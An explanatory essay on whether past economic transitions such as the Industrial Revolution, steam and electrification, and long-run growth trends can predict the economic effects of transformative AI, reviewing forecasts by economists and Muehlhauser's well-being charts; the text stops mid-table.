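# Historical analogies for transformative AI: do past transitions and long-run trends predict its effects?

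## What history is being asked to predict

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes human life on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, meaning the shift to machine production that began in Britain around 1760 and the lasting rise in economic growth that followed. There is no earlier case of transformative AI, so economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters who try to predict its effects study the Industrial Revolution itself, electricity and computers, plagues and world wars, and estimates of economic output that go back as far as a million years.

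Their predictions differ widely. Cunningham (2025) collected fourteen of them in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. The lowest is from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. The highest is from a model by the research group Epoch AI, in which world output is growing by 30 percent a year by 2035, though its lead author says he does not personally expect that so soon. An economy that grows at 2 percent a year is 22 percent larger after ten years, or about 23 percent larger with Acemoglu's addition. At 30 percent a year, it would be almost fourteen times as large.

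Forecasters across this range appeal to the same past. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who expect a boost of about 1.5 percentage points a year, note that the electric motor and the personal computer brought similar boosts. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get 1.3 points if AI repeats Europe's electrification in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it repeats the American digital boom around 2000. With Acemoglu's formula they got 0.68 points, roughly ten times his answer; MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the gap to their different inputs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, a number of economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient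 Giving, drew nearly the opposite lesson in a report on explosive growth, which means growth about ten times faster than today's. The report argues that growth has sped up so much over the whole of history that 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another rise.

Governments have to plan around one of these numbers, since every budget and pension plan assumes some rate of growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes the risks of being wrong in either direction. A government that borrows against an AI boom that never comes risks a debt crisis. One that plans for modest change but gets explosive growth may face mass job losses with an unemployment system built for much smaller ones.

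### Why the Industrial Revolution is the yardstick

The definition of transformative AI goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which explained the thinking behind Open Philanthropy's plan to make AI risk a major priority that year. Karnofsky first asked what the most significant developments in history were, and whether AI could compare with them. He considered the agricultural and industrial revolutions the most significant, so he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to one of them.

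Karnofsky knew this left a lot to judgment, and he added a more detailed version. AI would probably count if it met any one of three conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages.
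- It was itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as a surveillance system or a weapon.

The advantage of defining transformative AI by its effects is that a system with large gaps in its abilities would still qualify if it sped up science enough. It would not have to think like a person or match people at everything. The definition also compares AI to two past transitions, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Both happened within about the last 10,000 years, and one within the last 300, so Karnofsky thought it a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented.

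In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that readers kept taking the term too lightly because it reminded them of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. He responded with charts of six measures of well-being and human power, on which even the Black Death and the world wars look small beside the change that followed industrialisation.

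Some of the tenfold disagreement comes from the word "comparable", which is still ambiguous. *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (Clancy, 2026) reports that British output per person grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652, and by about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913. Growth became about fifteen times faster, which was a rise of about one percentage point. Multiplying today's 2 percent growth by fifteen gives 30 percent a year, while adding one percentage point gives 3 percent.

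To avoid this, some writers put a number in the definition. One common choice is growth in world output of 20 to 30 percent a year. Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal use a lower bar, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025): AI is transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical rate. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra workers and extra capital cannot account for.)

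### Growth rates and doubling times

Most of the argument uses GDP per person, which is an economy's yearly output divided by its population and adjusted for prices. It is a rough measure of how well people live. People in richer countries live longer, lose fewer children, work fewer hours and report higher life satisfaction. They also emit more carbon dioxide. These correlations don't prove that higher income is the cause.

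An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* multiplies its output by (1 + *g*) every year, so its output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At low rates, this is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (Britain, 1252–1652) | about 990 | 1.01 |
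| 1.02% (Britain, 1850–1913) | 68 | 1.16 |
| 2% (the United States, long-run average) | 35 | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 15 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

The last column matters because people have poor intuitions about percentages. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. "Twice as rich" sounds bold, but it implies growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make the country ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

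### Recovery, level shift and trend change

Historians and economists may mean different things when they say that an event "changed nothing" or "changed everything." Suppose an economy with an output of 100 grows by 2 percent a year, and in year 10 a disaster destroys a tenth of its output. Three things could happen next.

| Year | No disaster | Recovery | Level shift | Trend change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
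| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 20 | 149 | 149 | 134 | 147 |
| 30 | 181 | 181 | 163 | 198 |
| 50 | 269 | 269 | 242 | 358 |

In a recovery, the economy grows unusually fast after the disaster and is back on its old path by year 20. In a level shift, growth returns immediately to 2 percent, so output stays a tenth below the old path permanently. In the trend change shown here, survivors reorganise in a way that raises growth to 3 percent, and by year 50 the economy is a third larger than it would have been without the disaster.

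A level shift permanently lowers this economy's income by a tenth but leaves the trend unchanged, so a chart of growth rates will not show the lasting loss. In year 20, income is 149 in the recovery case and 147 in the trend-change case. That difference is far smaller than the error in most historical estimates, so someone writing in that year could not tell which of the two was under way.

Shifts can go upwards as well. Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in a 2023 projection that Cunningham summarises, treat AI as both kinds of change. They project a one-time gain of 18 percent spread over ten years, plus one extra percentage point of growth each year because AI helps people invent things. The two contributions are of similar size after 20 years. After a century, the one-time gain is still 18 percent, while the extra growth has made output about 2.7 times what it would have been at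 a baseline growth rate of 1.5 percent.

General-purpose technologies spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, lists steam, electricity and information technology, and thinks AI probably belongs with them. AI Frontiers describes the standard view, in which such technologies permanently raise a society's level of income, but growth then returns to its old rate. The article includes the Industrial Revolution as an example, which is hard to reconcile with the British figures above, where growth rose about fifteenfold and was still at the new rate sixty years later.

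### Halperin's two baselines

In *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, a November 2026 essay, the economist Basil Halperin tries to summarize economic history in a handful of charts.

Before the Industrial Revolution, nearly everyone was poor because they lived in a Malthusian economy. When wages rose, more children survived, the population grew, and the extra workers drove wages back down to near subsistence. Growth in income per person then rose, by Halperin's figures, from 0.01 percent a year to 0.1 percent from around 1750, 1 percent from around 1870, and about 2 percent in modern times.

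Two of his charts support different predictions. One shows GDP per person in the United States, his proxy for frontier growth, meaning growth in the most technically advanced economies. GDP per person has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. The Great Depression appears as a temporary dip, and running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web do not appear as separate events. The other chart shows that, over the past million years, the time world output takes to double has fallen from 100,000 years to about 35.

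Halperin says that expectations about future growth depend on which of these charts one anchors on. He does not choose among them, but he calls the long-run chart the most speculative.

The choice between the two charts is not quite straightforward, because they measure different things. The American chart shows income per person, while the world chart shows total output, which also grows when the population does. In a Malthusian economy, total output can accelerate for thousands of years while the typical person gets no richer, so population growth accounts for much of the long acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth fell well behind the long accelerating trend during the twentieth century. Forecasters who extrapolate the long-run trend therefore need to explain why growth should start accelerating again, and those who rely on the last 150 years need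 a reason to disregard the earlier accelerations.

Forecasters would call this a dispute over the reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. The 2 percent line is the obvious guide if AI belongs with electricity and the computer, but if AI belongs with farming and the factory, the guide is the few events that changed that line.

Argument does not seem to change people's minds much about how far AI will speed up economic growth. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding prediction records) and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. The organisers rewarded both groups for understanding each other's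 reasons, but afterwards the superforecasters had dropped to 2.5 percent and the experts had not moved. A follow-up in which 22 people who disagreed each spent 20 to 80 hours in discussion had the same result. According to the article, this is because the arguments on both sides are weak compared with people's existing beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence mostly unrelated to AI.

### How large, how fast, how good

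People who argue about AI and history often conflate how large AI's effects will be, how quickly they will come, and whether they will be good for people.

A growth rate depends on both the size of a gain and how quickly it arrives. An 18 percent gain adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth if it arrives over ten years, but about 0.4 if it is spread over forty. Electrification took around forty years and computerisation around twenty, by AI Frontiers' count, so a forecaster can think AI is as important as electricity and still expect little from it this decade. Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is under way and that standard theory allows explosive growth. They dispute only that such growth will come within 10 to 15 years, and make no claim about 2080.

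The speed of AI research is also distinct from the speed at which the economy around it changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, reported in the working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), experts forecast American growth of only around 4 percent a year even if AI soon surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. They disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. In an October 2026 interview reported in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025, since revised), Acemoglu conceded that AI agents had come faster than he expected but maintained that businesses were still slow to adopt them.

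We cannot tell from a growth figure whether AI's effects will be good. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which American growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, but workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent and nearly one in five people in cognitive occupations is out of work. Similarly, Kishtainy notes that output per worker rose in the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, and that wages caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI could cover a surveillance system that made dictatorship permanent as well as a cure for ageing. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle complains that few of the economists who study how far AI will raise productivity ask what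 the extra productivity will be for.

There are four competing answers to these questions, each based on a different view of the historical record. Some people think the Industrial Revolution mattered more than any other event in recorded history, so AI would have to be a very rare kind of event to matter as much. Others look at the steady 2 percent growth and expect AI to prolong it, as electricity and computers did. A third group thinks growth accelerates over the long run, and expects AI to restart that acceleration because the number of people would no longer limit production and invention. A fourth group thinks ordinary people gained from past technologies because the economy needed their labour, and may not gain from a technology that makes their labour unnecessary.

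## The view that one transition outweighs every other event on record

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, set out to measure how much human life improved after the Industrial Revolution, and whether anything else in recorded history came close. His answer, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, was that nothing did. He published it on his own website as a personal project, along with a shorter companion post. The argument has three steps:

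1. Six measures of human well-being stay nearly flat from 1000 BCE, and all six turn sharply for the better shortly after 1800.
2. No other event in recorded history, good or bad, changed their course on anything like that scale.
3. The effects of future developments may therefore differ by orders of magnitude, and people deciding which ones to work on should keep this in mind.

In the companion post, Muehlhauser offered three speculations. The first is that life was pretty awful by modern standards until the Industrial Revolution, and that most of what people care about then became vastly better within a century or two. The second is that productivity and, secondarily, political freedom would together explain most of the variation in human well-being over recorded history. The third is that ending the progress that began around 1800 would take the deaths of perhaps 15 percent of humanity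 or more. He warned that a little more study might make him revise or abandon these speculations, especially the last two.

### Six measures of well-being

Muehlhauser started from a list of things that make a life go well: happiness, health, money, relationships, and the power to live as one chooses, which he divided into energy, technology and political freedom. Nobody measured happiness or relationships until recently, so he left both out. He found six usable measures for the rest.

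Muehlhauser measured health by life expectancy at birth, because hunger, disease, war and accidents all lower it. Most estimates for ancient and medieval populations fall between 20 and 35 years, and he drew a line that rises slowly from 25 to 30. For income he used GDP per person, with figures from Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), De Long's is one of only two attempts to estimate long-run world growth that come close to best practice. Muehlhauser also included the share of people in extreme poverty, meaning on less than a dollar a day, because an extra $500 helps someone who lives on $2 a day far more than someone with $50,000 a year.

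Energy capture is all the food, fuel and raw material that people use. He included it because more energy makes almost any goal easier to reach. He uses war-making capacity as a stand-in for technology. He admits that it looks like an odd measure of well-being, but argues that a society that can bomb the other side of the world within hours can also send people and goods there, and that historians have always been keen to record wars.

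Both of these series come from the Stanford historian Ian Morris, who follows only the most developed region of the West and of the East at each date. In *Social Development*, an earlier version of the data, Morris (2010) gave the United States of 2000 the full 250 points for war-making and worked backwards. A standard rifle fired 20 to 30 rounds a minute in 1900 and at least 700 in 2000, for example, and artillery became perhaps twenty times as powerful. Morris settled on an overall ratio of 50 to 1 between war-making capacity in 2000 and in 1900. He called this a guesstimate and thought 100 to 1 just as plausible.

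The sixth measure is the share of people who live in democracies, which tend to respond to their citizens and protect their rights. Muehlhauser would rather have used the share of people who were not enslaved. He tried to build that series from many histories, and changed his mind several times about whether its trend would shift when the others did. Slavery faded in northern Europe during the Middle Ages but flourished in the Islamic world, and it was still expanding in Africa in the mid-nineteenth century. His rough guess is that the share of people who were not enslaved did not follow the other measures until about 1900, so he speculates that political freedom is a separate factor.

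| Measure | Before or around 1800 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | about 30 years | about 66 years |
| GDP per person (1990 dollars) | 195 | 6,539 |
| People in extreme poverty | nearly everyone | far fewer, after two centuries of decline |
| Energy capture, West (kilocalories per person per day) | 38,000 | 230,000 |
| War-making capacity, West (points) | 0.5 | 250 |
| People in democracies | 0.7% | 54% |

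The 0.7 percent is from Polity IV, a dataset that begins in 1800, and Muehlhauser assumed zero for earlier years. The 54 percent is from a different count, which Proto Thema's *Share of global population living in a democracy* (2021) takes from Our World in Data. Under Our World in Data's classification, there were no democracies in 1800.

His charts stop in 2000, when the share of people living in democracies peaked. The share fell from 50 to 32 percent in 2019, mainly because two rating organisations downgraded India. By the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of the world's people lived under autocratic rule, according to SweDev's (2026) summary of the V-Dem Institute's annual report. So one of the six measures has since lost about half of its gain, although much of the loss depends on how India is classified. This fits Muehlhauser's second speculation, that freedom can change independently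 of productivity, better than it fits the idea that all six measures rise together.

Much of the early data is guesswork. A critic posting as CarwilBJ complained on Twitter that several of the series project the values of about 1800 back to the beginning of time. De Long described inferring ancient incomes from population growth as a way to "make data up out of thin air" in Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of his paper.

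### What a linear axis hides

Anything that grows at a steady percentage rate looks flat and then explosive on a linear axis. If an economy grows by a steady 1 percent a year for a thousand years, 86 percent of the total increase comes in the last two centuries. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?*, raised this problem with Muehlhauser's charts soon after they appeared.

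De Long's income figures are a good test of this view. On a chart 10 centimetres tall, with zero at the bottom and the average income of 2000, 6,539 dollars, at the top, the 195 dollars of 1800 are 3 millimetres from the bottom. Between 1000 and 1300 average income fell by a third, from 133 to 89 dollars, which must have been dreadful to live through, but the line drops by less than a millimetre. Growth in the nineteenth century is also hard to see, since the line is only 1 centimetre up by 1900. Three-quarters of the rise comes after 1950.

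On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios. A doubling takes up the same height whether income goes from 100 to 200 dollars or from 3,000 to 6,000, and steady growth is a straight line. If the same 10 centimetres run from 89 to 6,539 dollars, the medieval fall takes up 9 millimetres and 1800 is almost 2 centimetres up. The slope of the line is the growth rate, which can be worked out from De Long's table:

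| Period | Growth per year, De Long's preferred series | Growth per year, without his adjustment for new goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1500 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1500–1800 | 0.12% | 0.11% |
| 1800–1850 | 0.87% | 0.18% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.65% | 0.95% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.76% | 1.06% |
| 1950–2000 | 2.83% | 2.12% |

De Long estimated that about three-quarters of what the world buys today did not exist in 1800. He said he would be very unhappy with his present income if he could spend it only on things people made before then. He therefore multiplied the growth since 1800 by a further factor of four, which he called somewhat arbitrary. Muehlhauser used the series that includes this adjustment.

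The break after 1800 is still visible on a logarithmic scale. In the preferred series, income rose 1.8-fold between the years 1 and 1800, then 34-fold in the next 200 years. Without the adjustment, the later rise is still more than eightfold. A reader who redrew Muehlhauser's charts on a logarithmic scale still found a sharp jump between about 1800 and 1870.

However, the break is less sharp than it looks on a linear chart. Without the adjustment, growth between 1800 and 1850 was barely faster than in the three centuries before, so the timing of the break depends on a correction that De Long admits is arbitrary. Growth also accelerated more than once. A single jump from a low steady rate to a high one would appear on a logarithmic chart as two straight lines, but De Long's line gets steeper in every period, partly because more and more countries industrialised.

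That pattern looks more like a long acceleration. Freitas-Groff reports that commenters who did the calculations found history bending more sharply than an exponential curve. The "very crude analysis" in AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) places the Industrial Revolution almost exactly where the earlier acceleration of world output would have put it.

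Morris, whose data the chart uses, objects to the flat line too. He says a linear chart gives a misleading impression of almost no change before 1800, and he regards the growth since then as an extreme case of a process that had been under way for thousands of years. In his figures, energy use per person in the West rose more than ninefold between 14,000 BCE and 1800, from 4,000 to 38,000 kilocalories a day, and has risen sixfold since. Muehlhauser's chart begins in 1000 BCE, when the figure was already 20,000, so it leaves out most of the earlier climb.

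Morris and Muehlhauser hardly disagree about the numbers. Morris is impressed that energy use grew ninefold before anyone built a factory, and Muehlhauser that this rise took almost 16,000 years while the sixfold rise took 200. The difference matters to a forecaster because a complete break gives little idea of when to expect another one, while an acceleration might continue.

### The deadliest events on record

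Muehlhauser next marked famous events on his charts and found that only the Industrial Revolution lined up with a turn. He then looked at the events most likely to have caused a downturn, the catastrophes that killed the largest share of the world's people within about three decades.

| Catastrophe | Share of humanity killed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 9.7% | 1345–1353 |
| Conquests of Genghis Khan | 9.5% | 1206–1227 |
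| An Lushan Rebellion | 5.6% | 755–763 |
| Xin Dynasty | 5.3% | 9–24 |
| Fall of the Ming Dynasty | 4.6% | 1635–1662 |
| Influenza pandemic | 3.3% | 1918–1919 |
| Second World War | 2.9% | 1939–1945 |
| Plague of Justinian | 2.7% | 541–544 |
| Taiping Rebellion | 1.6% | 1850–1864 |
| Mao's rule | 1.6% | 1949–1976 |
| Thirty Years' War | 1.4% | 1618–1648 |
| Stalin's rule | 1% | 1928–1953 |
| First World War | 0.8% | 1914–1918 |

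All of these figures are rough. For wars and tyrannies he started from Matthew White's *The Great Big Book of Horrible Things*, and for the three pandemics he made his own estimates. For the Plague of Justinian, for instance, he applied a guess at the death rate in Constantinople, 20 percent, to an empire of about 28 million people.

None of the thirteen seems to have had a lasting effect even on the size of the world's population. The Second World War killed more people than any other event, but it is only a small kink on a chart of world population. The chart has no kink for the Black Death, because yearly figures for the medieval period are interpolated from a few scattered estimates. Muehlhauser thinks that full data might show one, but that the overall trend would look much the same, since historians agree that population typically recovered from such losses within a few decades. He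 judged all of this by eye, without statistical tests.

Muehlhauser then asked how deadly a catastrophe would have to be to reverse the gains since 1800. He had no precedent to go by, because no event on record has quickly killed more than 10 percent of humanity, and none since the Industrial Revolution has killed more than 5 percent. The closest modern case is the First World War together with the influenza pandemic, which the war made worse. They killed about 4.1 percent of the world's people, and progress continued. He guessed that he would start to worry seriously at about four times that toll, a multiple he calls "somewhat arbitrary". That gives 16.4 percent, which he rounded to 15 to avoid false precision, or about 1.1 billion people in 2017.

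Muehlhauser was reluctant to start from the Black Death, although it killed more than twice as large a share of people. Medieval people lived close to subsistence both before and after the plague, and there was no rapid progress for it to interrupt. It may be easier to disrupt modern growth than it was to escape medieval poverty.

His figure of about 38 million deaths from the Black Death is also very uncertain. It is the geometric mean of his lowest plausible estimate, 21 million, and his highest, 68 million. The plague killed about 5 percent of humanity at the low end of that range and about 17 percent at the high end, which is above his 15 percent threshold. That threshold is best read as the point at which one careful person would become alarmed. He adds that something far less deadly, such as a worldwide authoritarian government, could have the same effect.

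### Causes, and take-offs that never happened

Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused the improvements after 1800, but says this is "quite plausibly wrong". Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain to between 1760 and 1830, while the trends in most of his measures shift between 1800 and 1880. He suggests that industry took time to spread beyond Britain, and that even in Britain it took decades to improve most people's lives.

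The cause of the change doesn't affect his claim about its size, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the change to predict the effects of AI. A new kind of machine might bring more gains if the earlier ones came mostly from machines, but it might not if they depended just as much on public health or better government.

He also considers whether some disaster prevented an earlier take-off. If humanity was about to industrialise when Rome fell, the fall of Rome was one of the most important events in history, but it would not show on his charts, because the line was flat before and after it. He accepts that this is possible but doubts it happened. Historians agree that the Industrial Revolution needed several conditions at once, though they disagree about which ones. A disaster could therefore have prevented a take-off only if every other condition was already in place. The ancient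 Mediterranean had Archimedes' mathematical physics, a working steam engine built by Heron of Alexandria, and a geared astronomical computer, and still did not industrialise.

This is a reasonable answer, but it creates a problem for the second step. If industrialisation needed several conditions, earlier events may have supplied some of them without raising incomes at the time. Some historians have argued that the Black Death did this by changing European society in ways that led to the Renaissance, then the Scientific Revolution, and eventually industry. Muehlhauser calls this possible but a very long chain of speculation, which is probably fair. Even so, while a flat line is good evidence that writing and the printing press did not make the average person much richer in the following centuries, it is poor evidence that the Industrial Revolution would have happened without them.

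### A cancer cure and AI

Muehlhauser illustrates the third step with a universal cure for cancer. It would add about 2.83 years to American life expectancy, and less in most other countries, where more people die of other causes before they are old enough to get cancer. Global life expectancy has risen by about 36 years since pre-industrial times, so by this measure the cure's effect would be roughly a thirteenth of the change that followed the Industrial Revolution. He expects it to have even less effect on people's power to live as they choose. He thinks AI that could automate most human labour would very probably have a vastly larger effect than the cure.

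Muehlhauser's charts give estimates for the past transition, but they cannot provide precise figures for the effects of such AI, which he says nobody has. They do show that a change many times larger than a cancer cure is possible, because one has already happened. Whether automating most labour would bring another depends on how much human labour limits the economy, which he does not discuss.

The charts also cannot be used to estimate how likely such AI is or when it might arrive. One transition in three thousand years is not enough to calculate a rate. The best candidate for a second, the invention of farming, predates both recorded history and his data.

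Nor do they show whether the effects would be good. War-making capacity has risen 500-fold since 1800, and Muehlhauser counts this as a sign of progress because the same technology makes fertiliser and penicillin. If AI produced a terrible new weapon, this measure would rise again. He is aware of the danger, and he lists both labour-automating AI and the prevention of a large-scale nuclear war as mattering far more than curing cancer. But he does not conclude that philanthropists should fund work on either. Work on an enormously important problem can still be a poor use of money if nobody can do much about it or plenty of people are already working on it.

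## The view that AI will extend a steady trend

This view starts from the steady 2 percent annual growth in American GDP per person over the past 150 years. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, notes in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023) that extending this trend has worked very well as a forecast. Electric motors, tractors and semiconductors did not change the trend, so perhaps AI won't either.

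People who take this view doubt that growth will depart from its past trend, that AI's effects will arrive within a few years, or both. The American growth record is evidence about the trend, while the case for a slow arrival comes mostly from the history of steam and electric power.

### A forecast from 1929

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of American GDP per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high, although the economist knows nothing of the Depression, the Second World War or the computer. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987.

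Jones was arguing with other economists. Their "endogenous growth" theories explained growth by things that governments and firms can change, such as investment, schooling and research. In these models, a permanent increase in one of them permanently raises the growth rate. After 1950 nearly all of them increased:

- The average American adult had 9.3 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986.
- American investment in machinery and other durable equipment rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent of GDP.
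- The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development grew from under 200,000 to almost a million.

Growth did not rise, and Jones concluded that either nothing since 1880 had a large, lasting effect on the American growth rate, or the effects had "miraculously" cancelled out. In his estimates for fifteen rich countries, a permanent increase in investment raises growth for at most eight to ten years. Income is a little higher afterwards, but its long-run growth rate is unchanged.

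The finding on investment is open to dispute. *A Defense of AK Growth Models*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used data going back to the nineteenth century and found a strong positive relationship between investment rates and growth. AK models are the endogenous growth models in which investment drives growth. The evidence on research is harder to dispute. In the simplest research-based models, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so a fivefold increase in researchers should have made growth five times as fast.

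However, the straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because growth varies so much from year to year that Jones could not measure the long-run average precisely. His 95 percent confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88, so on that test alone, the underlying growth rate could have doubled.

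The growth rate also drifted from 2.20 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74 percent after 1970, according to Jones (2002) in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, who calls the constant trend "only an approximation". Over 25 years, that gap changes income by about 12 percent. Growth was much less steady in other rich countries. In Japan, Germany and Italy, it jumped after the Second World War and then slowed for decades, which Jones thinks was probably due to rebuilding.

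### How a great invention can disappear in the total

It seems odd that electricity could change daily life so much and leave no mark on a chart of income. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. For a technology that makes existing activities cheaper,

*gain in output ≈ share of the economy affected × proportional fall in cost*

Suppose moving goods takes up 6 percent of an economy, and a new kind of vehicle halves the cost, which saves the economy 3 percent of its output. Even if transport became free, the saving would be only 6 percent. If the vehicle takes thirty years to spread, it raises annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, say from 2 percent to 2.1. Nobody could distinguish that from the ordinary ups and downs of the business cycle.

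The formula behind Acemoglu's low estimate for AI is a version of this multiplication, but it can also give large answers. If AI cut the cost of half of all economic activity by 30 percent over a decade, output would rise by 15 percent, adding about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. Past inventions had small effects in any one decade because each began in a small part of the economy and spread slowly.

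The formula works best for modest changes to things people already do. It leaves out new activities that nobody would have attempted at the old cost, and inventions in one industry that help another. These effects are what make a technology general-purpose, so the formula may be least accurate for the most important inventions.

### Railways, steam engines and electric motors

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel applied this reasoning to American railways, which many historians had considered indispensable. He asked how much more it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by canal, river and wagon. His answer, which he called the "social saving", was less than 5 percent of national output, or about two and a half years of growth at 2 percent. Gary Hawke later did the same for England and Wales in 1850 and found a saving of £9.7 million, a little under 2 percent of the £523 million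 economy.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) applied the method to steam engines in Britain. In 1900 prices, a horsepower of steam cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. British industry was using 9.66 million horsepower by 1910, which would have cost £76 million, or about 3.7 percent of GDP, with the engines of 1870. Better engines cut that cost by 49 percent, a saving of about 1.8 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, this adds about 0.05 percentage points a year.

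That figure covers only the falling cost of steam power. Crafts also counted the growing stock of engines and the railways, but steam's total contribution never matched the 0.68 percentage points a year that computers and communications equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. His estimates leave out spillovers to other industries, which he thinks may have been much larger after 1850.

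Steam power also took decades to have its main effect on productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when steam engines were only about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock. Early low-pressure engines burned too much coal to compete with water wheels in many places. High-pressure steam was not safe and economical until engineers had better boilers, and textile mills did not get a suitable boiler until the 1840s. Crafts estimates that the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity was about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts the peak effect about a hundred years after Watt.

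The first commercial power stations opened in 1882. *AI's three stage revolution*, an essay comparing AI with factory electrification, reports that electricity still supplied only 25 percent of the energy used in factories in 1909 and did not become the main source until the 1920s, about 40 years after those stations opened.

David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, explains the wait by looking at how factories worked. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from these to every machine. Owners stacked the floors on top of each other to keep the shafts short. A factory that put an electric motor in place of the engine but kept the shafts and belts gained little. The larger savings came when each machine had its own motor:

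- Buildings no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts, so they were cheaper to construct.
- Factories could spread out on one floor.
- Managers could place machines in the order that materials passed through them.
- Workers could service one section without stopping the rest.

Engineers understood much of this by 1900, but it made no sense to tear down a steam-powered factory that still worked. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, where demand was growing quickly and firms were building new plants anyway.

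Reorganising around a new technology can lower measured productivity at first and raise it later, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm of 100 people might produce 100 units a year, then take ten people off production for a year to redesign its processes. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent, even though the redesign has value that the statistics don't count. The next year all 100 people are back in production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent, which overstates the improvement because part of the rise is the return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

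A disappointing productivity figure is therefore weak evidence against a new technology. It isn't evidence for one either, since a useless technology that distracts ten people for a year also lowers output to 90.

These histories are stronger evidence that AI's effects will be delayed than that the delay will last decades. Kishtainy points out that computers had their effect much faster than steam did, and expects AI to have its effect faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. The drop in the lag from 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity also suggests that AI's will be shorter, although two cases are too few to establish a trend.

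### AI as normal technology

The best-known application of this history to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its economic and social effects will unfold over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean minor.

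The essay distinguishes between invention, which produces new AI methods, innovation, which turns methods into products, and adoption, when people and organisations start to use those products. Each has its own limits on how fast it can go, so rapid invention need not bring rapid change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides adoption into an early stage and a later stage of adaptation. The table combines his AI examples with the history of the electric factory.

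| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
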